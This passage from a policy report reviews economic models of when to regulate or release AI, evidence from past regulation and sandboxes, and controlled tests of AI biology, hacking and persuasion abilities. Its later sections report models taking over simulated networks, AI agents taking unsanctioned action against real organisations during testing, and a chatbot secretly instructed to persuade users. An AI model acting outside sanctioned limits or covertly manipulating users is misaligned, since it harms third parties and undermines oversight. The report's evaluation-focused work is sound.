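Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles gave different advice in the first version of the paper (2023). They found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and recommended combining mandatory testing with liability. They counted it as an advantage that developers wouldn't need approval. In that version, the developer chose how novel to make its algorithm, and more novel algorithms were riskier. A regulator who could only approve or refuse the finished product couldn't stop developers from building algorithms that were too risky.

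The 2026 version introduces disagreement about risk but assumes the algorithm already exists, so it leaves out a company's decision about how risky a product to build. Because frontier companies do make that decision, a government that adopted the two-stage rule might still want liability to influence what they develop.

### When slow adoption is best

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. The economy has many sectors, all using an old technology. A new technology improves faster and could replace the old one in every sector, but there is some chance of a "disaster", in which the new technology proves to have many harmful uses. After a disaster, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The paper's example is schools that adopt chatbots and can't get rid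 of them after learning that they harm students.

Nobody knows at the start whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming. A sector should switch once its immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being trapped. That expected loss depends on how likely a disaster still is, how soon it would arrive, how likely the sector is to be trapped, and how much it would then lose. The less damage a disaster would do in a sector, the earlier that sector should switch.

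In the paper's numerical illustration, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent. There is a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average and do damage worth between one and five times a sector's output. Half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. With these figures, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new technology fully if it grows by 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

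In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster growth in a technology can justify slower adoption, for two reasons. First, they assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a technology that improves faster can also do more harm. Second, when output is growing quickly, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices only a small part of them. According to their formula, when growth is faster, the first sectors should adopt the technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous sectors should wait longer. If the damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

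Some of the delay comes from two assumptions that don't fit AI well. One is that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is little to gain from switching at first. The other is that learning is slow, so after 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming has fallen only from 20 percent to about 8 percent. If AI's dangers became apparent within two or three years, the same reasoning would support a much shorter wait.

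In this model, there is a case for government action because companies consider only the damage they would suffer themselves, and so adopt the technology too quickly. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. If every sector paid the same tax on using the technology, these platforms could still be among the first to adopt it. In the model, a different tax for each sector would solve the problem, but the government would need to know a great deal about the damage in each one.

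A simpler policy lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely and makes high-risk sectors wait until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman also call this a regulatory sandbox, although it involves no supervised trial. They prove that some version of it would be better than no regulation. It resembles the EU's AI Act, which places special duties on high-risk uses, more than it resembles a law that requires approval for each frontier model. It would do little about the theft of a model's weights, because thieves wouldn't keep to the permitted sectors.

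### Learning by using AI

For simplicity, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many people use the technology. If that were true, society would learn as much by waiting as by using it. In the worked example, a government that could learn everything while nobody used the system would get 8 from waiting, compared with 7 from the trial.

Many people in the AI industry believe the opposite. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said of AI's risks that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) examines what follows if Altman is right.

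Gans's model also has two periods. The government chooses what share of the economy uses AI in the first period, and if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals that share. For example, if half the economy uses a harmful AI, the chance of discovering the harm is 50 percent. The government then chooses how much AI to allow in the second period.

Suppose the benefit of full use is 10 per period, the damage is 40 per period if AI is harmful, and the chance of that is 30 percent. In the first period alone, the expected damage of 12 exceeds the benefit. But full use reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is safe, which has a 70 percent chance, people go on using it and gain another 10. The expected total is 10 − 12 + 7 = 5, so the government should allow full use immediately. In this example, that holds as long as the chance of harm is below 40 percent. Without the benefit of learning, the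 limit would be 25 percent.

This assumes that people can stop using AI when they discover the harm. If they can't, the best policy is often to allow AI in only part of the economy. With the same benefits and damages, suppose one official puts the chance of harm at 24 percent and another puts it at 26 percent. If neither could learn anything, the first would allow AI everywhere and the second would allow it nowhere. If they can learn from use but can't reverse it, the first should be more cautious and allow AI in about 53 percent of the economy, and the second should be bolder and allow it in about 47 percent.

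Gans compares this with "lab learning", where researchers can discover the harm without anyone using the product. When use is reversible, lab learning gives no reason to go faster or slower in the first period. When use is irreversible, it can justify delay, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Much of the disagreement between the two papers therefore comes from one assumption about how people learn.

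Gans thinks pre-release testing works well for products such as drugs and buildings, which behave much the same in a test as in ordinary use. It works less well when the effects depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but still change people's behaviour once everyone has it. Gans also says that most of the recent worries about AI concern harms with precedents, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity threats. His model does not apply well to catastrophes, because the worst first-period outcome it allows is a moderate loss that people learn from.

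In his 2024 Project Syndicate column *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends more small-scale experiments, rather than a pause in AI development, to identify harms while the damage can still be limited. He assumes that AI's unintended consequences will probably be hard to reverse, which is the case in his model where partial use is best. When the consequences are reversible, the model implies that the government should allow either full use or none rather than small experiments, because a trial with a tenth of the users has only a tenth of the chance of finding the harm.

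Guerreiro and colleagues are more hopeful about small trials. In their model, each additional test user teaches less than the one before, so a trial with a tenth of the population might have, say, a 32 percent chance of producing useful information. Their model also assumes that everyone knows whether the trial was informative, whereas in Gans's model, if no harm appears, the government can't tell whether AI is safe or the lack of harm was just luck.

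### How weak rules can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a situation in which a weak rule makes products less safe than no rule at all. Starting with weak rules and strengthening them later may therefore be risky, even for a government that is unsure what to do. The paper's model has no uncertainty and no learning, so it is about how strict a rule should be and whom it should cover, rather than when to introduce it.

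A general developer builds a model and puts some effort into making it safe. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use and can make it safer still. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's safety costs rise with the square of the work it does, so doubling the work quadruples the cost.

In the simplest case, with revenue split equally, each company contributes 0.25 units of safety, so the product reaches 0.5, and each makes a profit of about 0.19. If the government then requires the specialist, but not the general developer, to make sure the finished product reaches 0.49, the product already meets the requirement. But the general developer stops doing safety work, because it knows the specialist will have to reach 0.49 anyway. The specialist does all 0.49 units itself, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The developer's profit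 rises to about 0.25, while the specialist's falls almost to zero, though the specialist stays in business because a tiny profit is better than none.

With the same costs and an equal split of revenue, any required level between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety from 0.5 to the required level. A requirement of 0.49 therefore lowers safety by only 0.01, but one near the bottom of the range lowers it by almost a quarter. The general developer ignores a requirement below 0.375, because it would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. A requirement above 0.5 can't backfire.

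Laufer illustrates the idea in an article for Fast Company Middle East with a company that builds an application for writing clinical notes. If rules apply only to that company, the developer of the underlying model may do less safety work and leave the rest to the company. The product may be no safer, even though the regulated company does more safety work.

Stricter rules on both companies do much better. Suppose the general developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1. Safety doubles, and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. The companies couldn't get there through a voluntary agreement, because each would gain by breaking it and relying on the other's work. A rule makes the agreement binding, which gives AI companies an innocent reason to ask for regulation. Cochrane suspects that they want to keep competitors out, and the same company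 could have both motives.

Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist will backfire. They also find this effect when companies choose performance as well as safety. In one example with three specialists, a rule on the specialists alone makes two of the three products less safe.

However, a weak rule can backfire only if the general developer was already doing some safety work. In the model, it does this work because customers pay for safety, and nobody outside the transaction is harmed. For dangers that customers don't care about, such as an AI model's usefulness to criminals, a developer might do no safety work without a rule, in which case a weak rule could not reduce it. The model also covers only minimum safety standards, so it is not an argument against weaker measures of other kinds, such as a duty to report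 accidents. For legislatures, the model suggests that a modest standard for companies that use AI in hospitals or banks could make frontier developers less careful, unless those developers have duties of their own.

### Which assumptions matter most

Whether to release now depends heavily on whether the release can be reversed. In the worked example, releasing now beats the trial as long as the company can stop the harm before it reaches 55. But withdrawing a product doesn't undo the harm it has already done. Switching off a model doesn't recover data that criminals have stolen with its help. The models by Gans and by Guerreiro and colleagues allow a government to withdraw AI after one period. The damage in that period may be small if a chatbot gives poor legal advice, but one period could be too long if a model helps someone start a pandemic.

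The models also differ on whether a small trial can reveal a large-scale harm. Rare harms are hard to catch this way. If an AI system seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users has only about a 10 percent chance of producing a single case, while a release to 100 million people would produce about 1,000. Other harms may not show up in any ordinary trial, because volunteers and trusted companies are unlikely to use an AI model as criminals would, and a trial in one town can't show what happens to wages when every employer has the system. Researchers can look for some of these dangers directly, for instance by hiring experts to attack a model before its release, but that is lab learning, which favours waiting for the results.

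The last major assumption is about who bears the loss. If companies paid for all the harm they caused, could afford to, and agreed with the government about the risks, there would be much less need for rules in advance. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know more than regulators and the two sides mostly agree. But they note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies. That would leave companies to pay from their own funds, and a company has too little reason to prevent a harm large enough to bankrupt it.

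These models leave out some arguments for waiting. Their governments follow the evidence and never protect large companies from competition or use their powers to censor. Guerreiro and colleagues mention such regulatory capture as a significant risk, along with the cost of compliance, but include neither in their calculations. In the worked example, if the regulator refused half of the safe systems after a successful trial, the plan would be worth 3 instead of 7. Longer-lasting benefits also weaken the case for a trial. If the system yielded 10 in each of six periods instead of two and the total harm stayed the same, releasing it immediately would be worth 40 and the trial 39.

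No model can settle these questions without data, because its answer depends on the numbers put into it. Acemoglu and Lensman set the chance of disaster at 20 percent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, which was about 10 percent, to allow for lesser harms. They acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values that matter. Governments could measure some of these values, such as how often trials catch problems that later appear at full scale, or how long companies take to notice a harm and stop it. Earlier regulatory sandboxes may offer some evidence on both. The chance of a catastrophe that has never happened is much harder to measure, and in most of these models a small change in that number can change the recommendation from release to delay.

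## What earlier regulations and sandboxes did to innovation and safety

Economists have studied what happened after governments regulated medicines, cars, personal data and much else. To measure a rule's effect, they have to estimate what would have happened without it, usually by making a comparison with companies the rule didn't cover or with the years before it took effect. Critics of these studies mostly dispute whether that comparison is valid.

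### Start-ups and apps under the EU's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their data, and regulators can fine violators up to 4 percent of their worldwide revenue.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in technology start-ups in the EU and the United States, using 21,726 deals from July 2017 to September 2018. After GDPR took effect, the number of EU deals each week fell by 17.6 percent relative to American ones, and the average deal raised 39.6 percent less. The effect was especially large for companies less than three years old.

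The study covers only about four months under the new law, and it measures the gap between two places. If an investor moves one deal from Berlin to Boston, the gap widens by two deals, although Europe has lost only one. MediaPost's *GDPR Chill* reports that the EU was roughly flat from 2017 to 2018 while the United States and other places gained 50 percent. Europe might have missed some of that growth even without the law.

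The published version of the study, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), gives a better reason to blame the law. It found the largest effects among companies that were newer, relied on data or sold to consumers, whereas a general European slump should have hurt other companies about as much. INFORMS, which publishes the journal, says this version covers almost a year under the law. The size of the effect is less certain. A press release from the Data Catalyst Institute, which supported Wagman's research, gives later figures of 26.1 percent fewer deals a month and 33.8 percent less money per deal. A follow-up by Jin, Leccese and colleagues, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025), found that established American investors also became less likely to lead European deals or to fund them alone.

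In a second study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. The economists estimate that consumers would lose 32 percent of the value they get from apps in the long run.

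The law covers any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based, so researchers had no obvious group of unaffected apps for comparison. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google caused most of the disappearances. Google was removing outdated apps and apps without privacy policies from its store at about the same time, and the store lost 116,654 apps on a single day more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law, and had lost nearly as many before it.

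This objection is strong against the figure for disappearing apps but weaker against the figure for new apps. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up can't have been the cause. The fall began before the law took effect, possibly because developers anticipated the law or because the app market was maturing.

The loss of new apps also mattered more to consumers than the disappearance of existing ones. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, but the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers couldn't tell which apps would succeed, so some of the ideas they abandoned as unpromising would have become popular.

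People gained some privacy in return, as apps asked for less sensitive information after the law, although they had begun doing so before it. The estimated 32 percent loss doesn't count any benefit from better privacy that users don't notice.

### French companies with 49 employees

French labour law becomes much stricter when a company reaches 50 employees. For example, the company must set up a works council and a health and safety committee. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses records of 182,347 French companies from 1994 to 2007 to test whether this discourages invention.

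Larger companies are generally more likely to file patents, but the share that file drops suddenly just below 50 employees. Those companies may differ from others in some other way, so the economists also looked at what happened when foreign demand for a company's products rose. On average, a 10 percent larger market led exporters to file about 1.1 percent more patents. Companies with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, presumably because a successful invention would have made them grow to 50 employees or more.

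From these results, the economists estimate that the rules reduce economy-wide innovation by 5.7 percent. That number depends heavily on their model of how companies grow, since the data directly show only that companies near the limit behave differently. The rules reduced only minor inventions. A company that will cross the limit anyway has reason to aim for an invention worth the extra cost.

An AI law with a size threshold could discourage companies just below it in the same way. This effect would be weaker for the largest developers, which are already well past any likely threshold.

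Counting patents can also miss changes in the direction of research. According to Bryan and Teodoridis, American companies and scientists were studying dozens of types of nuclear reactor in the 1950s. By 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and light water reactors came to dominate the industry worldwide, although even then experts didn't consider them the most promising design for efficiency or safety.

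### Medicines

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was still reviewing it when reports of the defects arrived, so it never went on sale in the United States. The scare helped pass a 1962 law requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The law also gave the FDA control over clinical trials and removed the agency's 180-day deadline for decisions.

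Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. His statistical model, fitted to the 15 years up to 1962, predicted that they would have kept introducing about 41 a year. He then compared the value of the lost drugs with the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones, and concluded that the 1962 drug law, on balance, cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

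Peltzman's forecast uses only fifteen observations, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law. In his model, changes in the market explain that earlier fall. As a check, he compared the United States with Britain. The comparison implies that the law reduced new drugs by about 54 percent in the late 1960s, while his model implies 66 percent. He thinks the comparison understates the effect because the law also discouraged British companies, which wanted to sell in America.

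The study's larger gap is safety, which Peltzman left for a separate work. Defenders of drug approval also argue that it makes doctors and patients more willing to try new drugs, which gives companies a reason to develop them. But delay does great harm when a product works and people urgently need it. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

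Thalidomide is an awkward example for both sides. An article from the Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who think that even the 1962 law would not have kept the drug off the market. If they are right, the delay protected Americans because people in other countries took the drug in the meantime and its effects became known. Delaying an AI model could protect a country in the same way, but only if the developer released it elsewhere first and the harm showed up there quickly.

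### Medical devices

Medical devices offer better comparisons than drugs, because governments have treated similar devices differently. One example is stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. For many years the FDA required a large randomised trial before approving a stent, while European regulators often accepted laboratory tests or a small trial without a control group. According to a summary from the LSE, American doctors could choose from 11 stents and European doctors from 39.

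*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, by Matthew Grennan and Robert Town, weighs this wider choice against the risk of using a bad stent. Their model implies that without information from required tests, doctors would find new stents so risky that the market would shut down. They conclude that the American rules were close to ideal and that more testing before approval could have raised the benefits of the European market by 20 percent. These results come from a model of one product whose risks doctors understood fairly well, but the study is unusual in estimating how much people gain from testing.

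Approval can be especially slow for whoever goes first. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern found that the first company to introduce a new kind of high-risk device waited 7.2 months (34 percent) longer for FDA approval than companies that followed. She estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing the device to market. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* contrasts this with drugs, where being first is an advantage.

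The extra wait had little to do with how novel the technology was, and it became shorter when the FDA published clear guidelines. Much of the delay therefore seems to have come from companies and officials working out what evidence was needed. The first AI developers to deal with a new regulator could face the same problem unless the regulator publishes its tests in advance. Stern's comparison includes only devices that the FDA eventually approved, and it doesn't weigh faster approval against safety, as a discussion of her project at the IGERT 2013 Video Hall (2013) shows.

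The FDA also sometimes relaxes its rules for a type of device by moving it to a less strict class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared types that the FDA moved with similar types that it didn't. When the FDA moved a type from the strictest of its three classes to the middle one, patent filings and applications to the agency rose by 140 to 315 percent, and the increase in serious adverse events was not statistically significant.

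When the FDA moved types of medical device from the middle risk class to the lowest, which generally requires only registration, serious adverse events fell. Rogers attributes much of this to liability. Complying with the middle class's rules had given companies a defence in court, and when they lost it they had more reason to prevent injuries. The improvement was greatest among large companies, which have more to lose in a lawsuit than small ones that can go bankrupt.

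The percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, notes that each device type averaged only one new device every two years before it moved out of the strictest class. Commenting on an earlier version, he also found the results for adverse events after such moves mixed and somewhat noisy. Rogers studied established devices, and he warns that relaxing the rules early, while people are still discovering how a device can fail, may increase both innovation and risk.

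### Lives that rules save

It is hard to count the people a safety rule protects, because nobody knows who would otherwise have been hurt. Cars are one of the easier cases, since crashes are common enough for researchers to compare vehicles with and without a particular device. In 2015 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 American lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The agency estimated how much each device reduced the risk of death, then calculated how many more people would have died without it. Its total includes devices that manufacturers installed before any rule required them, so regulation accounts for only some of the lives saved.

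Peltzman argued in 1975 that early American car safety standards saved no lives overall, because drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously. As in his drug study, he projected the death rate from the years before the standards, and he found that about as many people died as the projection predicted. He thought the standards made people in cars safer but not pedestrians. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later studied American seat belt laws and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers more dangerous to others, though they concluded that belts saved fewer lives than the government believed. The equivalent risk with AI is that people may check a model's answers less carefully once a regulator has approved it.

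Rare disasters are much harder to study than car crashes. Suppose an AI law reduces the chance of a disaster from 2 percent a year to 1 percent. Over ten years, the chance of no disaster is 82 percent without the law and 90 percent with it. Most likely there would be no disaster either way, and a researcher who compared outcomes with and without the law would then find some lost investment and no benefit, even though the law had halved the annual risk.

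Adding up the published results will tend to make regulation look worse than it is, because economists can look up patents, deals and new products in a database, but no database lists prevented disasters. The harms of regulation can be hard to measure too, since nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner. Even the evidence on lost innovation is sometimes weak. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026) says that, until recently, the evidence that delays under the EU's current device rules reduce innovation came largely from self-reports.

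### Sandboxes

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a regulatory sandbox in 2016, and many other regulators have copied it. It lets selected companies try new financial products on real customers, under supervision and usually for a few months. Giulio Cornelli and three other economists found that after entering the sandbox, companies raised about 15 percent more capital than similar companies that hadn't entered, and their chance of raising any capital rose by about half.

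The FCA chose which companies entered the sandbox, looking for real innovation, a benefit to consumers and readiness to run a test. Investors like some of the same things, so these companies might have raised more money even if the sandbox did nothing.

Companies entered in groups at different times, so Cornelli and his colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing companies that had just entered with ones that entered later. Both were good enough for the FCA to accept. But a company may apply just when it is ready to grow, and this kind of comparison can't fully rule that out. The study also measures capital, so it doesn't show whether the trials caught harmful products before they reached more customers. Governments would need to know that before relying on sandboxes for AI safety.

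The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026), companies can use them to develop and test a system for a limited time before selling it, sometimes in real-world conditions, and reports on the sandboxes must include lessons and, where relevant, suggested changes to the Act. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the deadline for national sandboxes by a year, to August 2027. Much of the system isn't operating, so nobody can measure its effects yet.

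The same amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems. They will now apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. (The separate duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025.) The European Commission had asked for a delay partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply weren't ready. The delay shows that passing a law early doesn't guarantee that it will be applied early. It is also some evidence against the fear that governments never revise early rules, although the EU postponed these duties without repealing them.

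Some American states have their own programmes. Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, which can relax particular rules for a company while it tests a product. Under one agreement, announced in January 2026, Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. If the system made a dangerous mistake once in 100 renewals, the reviews would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one. At one in 1,000, the chance would be only 22 percent. A Texas law that also took effect in January 2026 allows AI trials of up to 36 months.

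These programmes are most useful to companies that want to use AI in a regulated profession such as medicine. A frontier developer has less reason to join, because few existing rules prevent it from releasing a model.

### What transfers to frontier AI

People who want approval before release often propose an FDA for AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain which conditions make drug approval workable, and frontier AI lacks several of them. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, whereas a developer can update a model or connect it to new tools after release. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely it is. Companies also can't easily hide a drug trial, because it involves hospitals and outside scientists, but they can train and test an AI model on their own computers.

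Frontier AI does meet one condition, because a regulator can keep track of the companies. As in medicine, the companies also make much of their money from new products. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug company behaves well in front of the FDA because it will need approval again. An AI company would need approval again every few months. That could make it more careful about testing, but would also make it more eager to please officials in the ways Cochrane fears. Carpenter and Ezell think that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could make approval more practical.

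The device studies favour starting with strict tests and relaxing them as regulators learn how products fail. This is close to the opposite of waiting for experience before making any rules. Companies and researchers are still discovering how frontier models fail, so Rogers' reassuring results for older devices don't yet apply to these models. His results do suggest that strict rules can greatly discourage new companies, and that a government should decide in advance what evidence would lead it to relax the rules.

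The privacy studies are most relevant to a law that covers everyone who uses AI. GDPR applied to small app developers as well as Google, and a broad AI law might discourage start-ups in much the same way. A law that covered only frontier developers would spare start-ups most of the paperwork, but start-ups that build products on frontier models would still have to wait if a regulator delayed a release.

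Governments could make the effects of AI laws easier to measure than those of GDPR. If they required companies to report accidents for a year or two before other duties began, researchers would know how common accidents were without those duties. They could also introduce a duty at different times for similar companies, much as the FCA admitted companies to its sandbox in groups. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so even a well-planned comparison would include very few companies.

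## What controlled tests of AI systems can tell a regulator, and for how long

There are so few frontier developers to compare that a government that wants evidence will have to get much of it by testing their models. People who want to experiment before regulating are relying on such tests to answer their questions while the answers still matter. Researchers have run large tests of whether AI can break into computer networks, change people's political views, or help amateurs with laboratory biology.

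### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI models outperform experts on some written biology tests, so many people fear that they could help an amateur make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, looked for this effect in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. A random half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the others could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on harmless versions of the steps in building a virus.

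Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three main tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. Participants in both groups said YouTube helped them most.

However, so few people succeeded that the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from about 7 percent to about 12 percent. Pooling the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. So mid-2025 models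 probably helped beginners a little, and very probably didn't triple their chances.

The trial gives some idea of which obstacles might remain with later models, but it can't put a limit on what those models can do. In one task the models often gave wrong answers that beginners couldn't recognise as wrong, and a better model would make fewer of these mistakes. Practical lab skill is harder to get from a chatbot, however much information it provides. The researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model while the trial was running, and the paper came out six months after the last session.

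In hacking, a similar reassurance no longer holds. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that publicly available models now let beginners carry out complex attacks that even fairly technical people couldn't manage with 2025 chatbots. Biology may change more slowly, because an AI agent can carry out a whole cyberattack on a computer, but a person still has to do the laboratory work in biology.

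### Attacks on simulated networks

UK AISI measures AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to take over without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one. That range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder. It failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

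In May, about a month after that failure, a newer version of the same model solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The AI Security Institute had cautioned in April that the failure might not mean much. The model had got stuck on the network's ordinary IT systems, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack industrial ones. On the ranges in general, the model was also still improving when it reached the testers' limit on computing.

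UK AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure. UK AISI's chief executive wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", and the UK's AI minister said it had been expected to last until 2027.

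The test was easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. But UK AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), because the models did original security research it had never seen from a model. The models may therefore be more capable than the test showed, even though a well-defended company may be harder to attack than Zero Energy.

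Safeguards also protect people only while the developer controls the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and try to remove the safeguards. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that these open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tests, and it found a smaller gap in later tests.

A pass-or-fail test on one network can make progress look more sudden than it is. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 separate challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. That is a large improvement, but a much less sudden one than going from no successes on Zero Energy to success every time.

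Success on a test also doesn't mean that damage will follow. Epoch AI describes sceptics who note that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without causing a catastrophe. Tests of attacking ability don't account for defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

Testing can be dangerous too. In 10 of 122 runs of a UK AI Security Institute exercise in July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

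### Persuasion in surveys and in ordinary use

Many people worry that AI will manipulate voters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had volunteers discuss British policy questions by text with an AI model or a person trying to change their minds. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than they did. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

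AI seems to have won mostly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. AI's influence on opinions also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

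These volunteers had signed up for a study in which someone might argue with them for 15 minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that slips politics into everyday use, which is closer to what people fear. They built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for whatever they liked. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support for the policy by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points in another group that had a single openly persuasive conversation.

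The secret persuader had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40 percent of users still never saw a mention. Lack of opportunity explains only part of the weak result. Even if the entire effect came from the 60 percent who did see a mention, the effect on them was only about a sixth as large as that of the open conversation. A passing remark is probably less persuasive than a sustained argument.

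The results don't conflict, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured what AI can do once a conversation starts, while Velez and colleagues measured how often such conversations start. The survey experiments alone would have given a legislator good reason to fear covert manipulation by chatbots. The field experiment removes much of that reason, but not all of it, because the margin of error on its 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and a shift of 3 points would decide many elections. The field experiment also has little bearing on open persuasion, such as a campaign that uses AI to text voters.

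This reassurance may last longer than one about what a model can't do, because it depends on how often people talk to chatbots about politics. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily change that, but a different product might. The changes to the home page helped raise the share of users who had seen a mention from a third to 60 percent in three weeks.

### How long a result lasts

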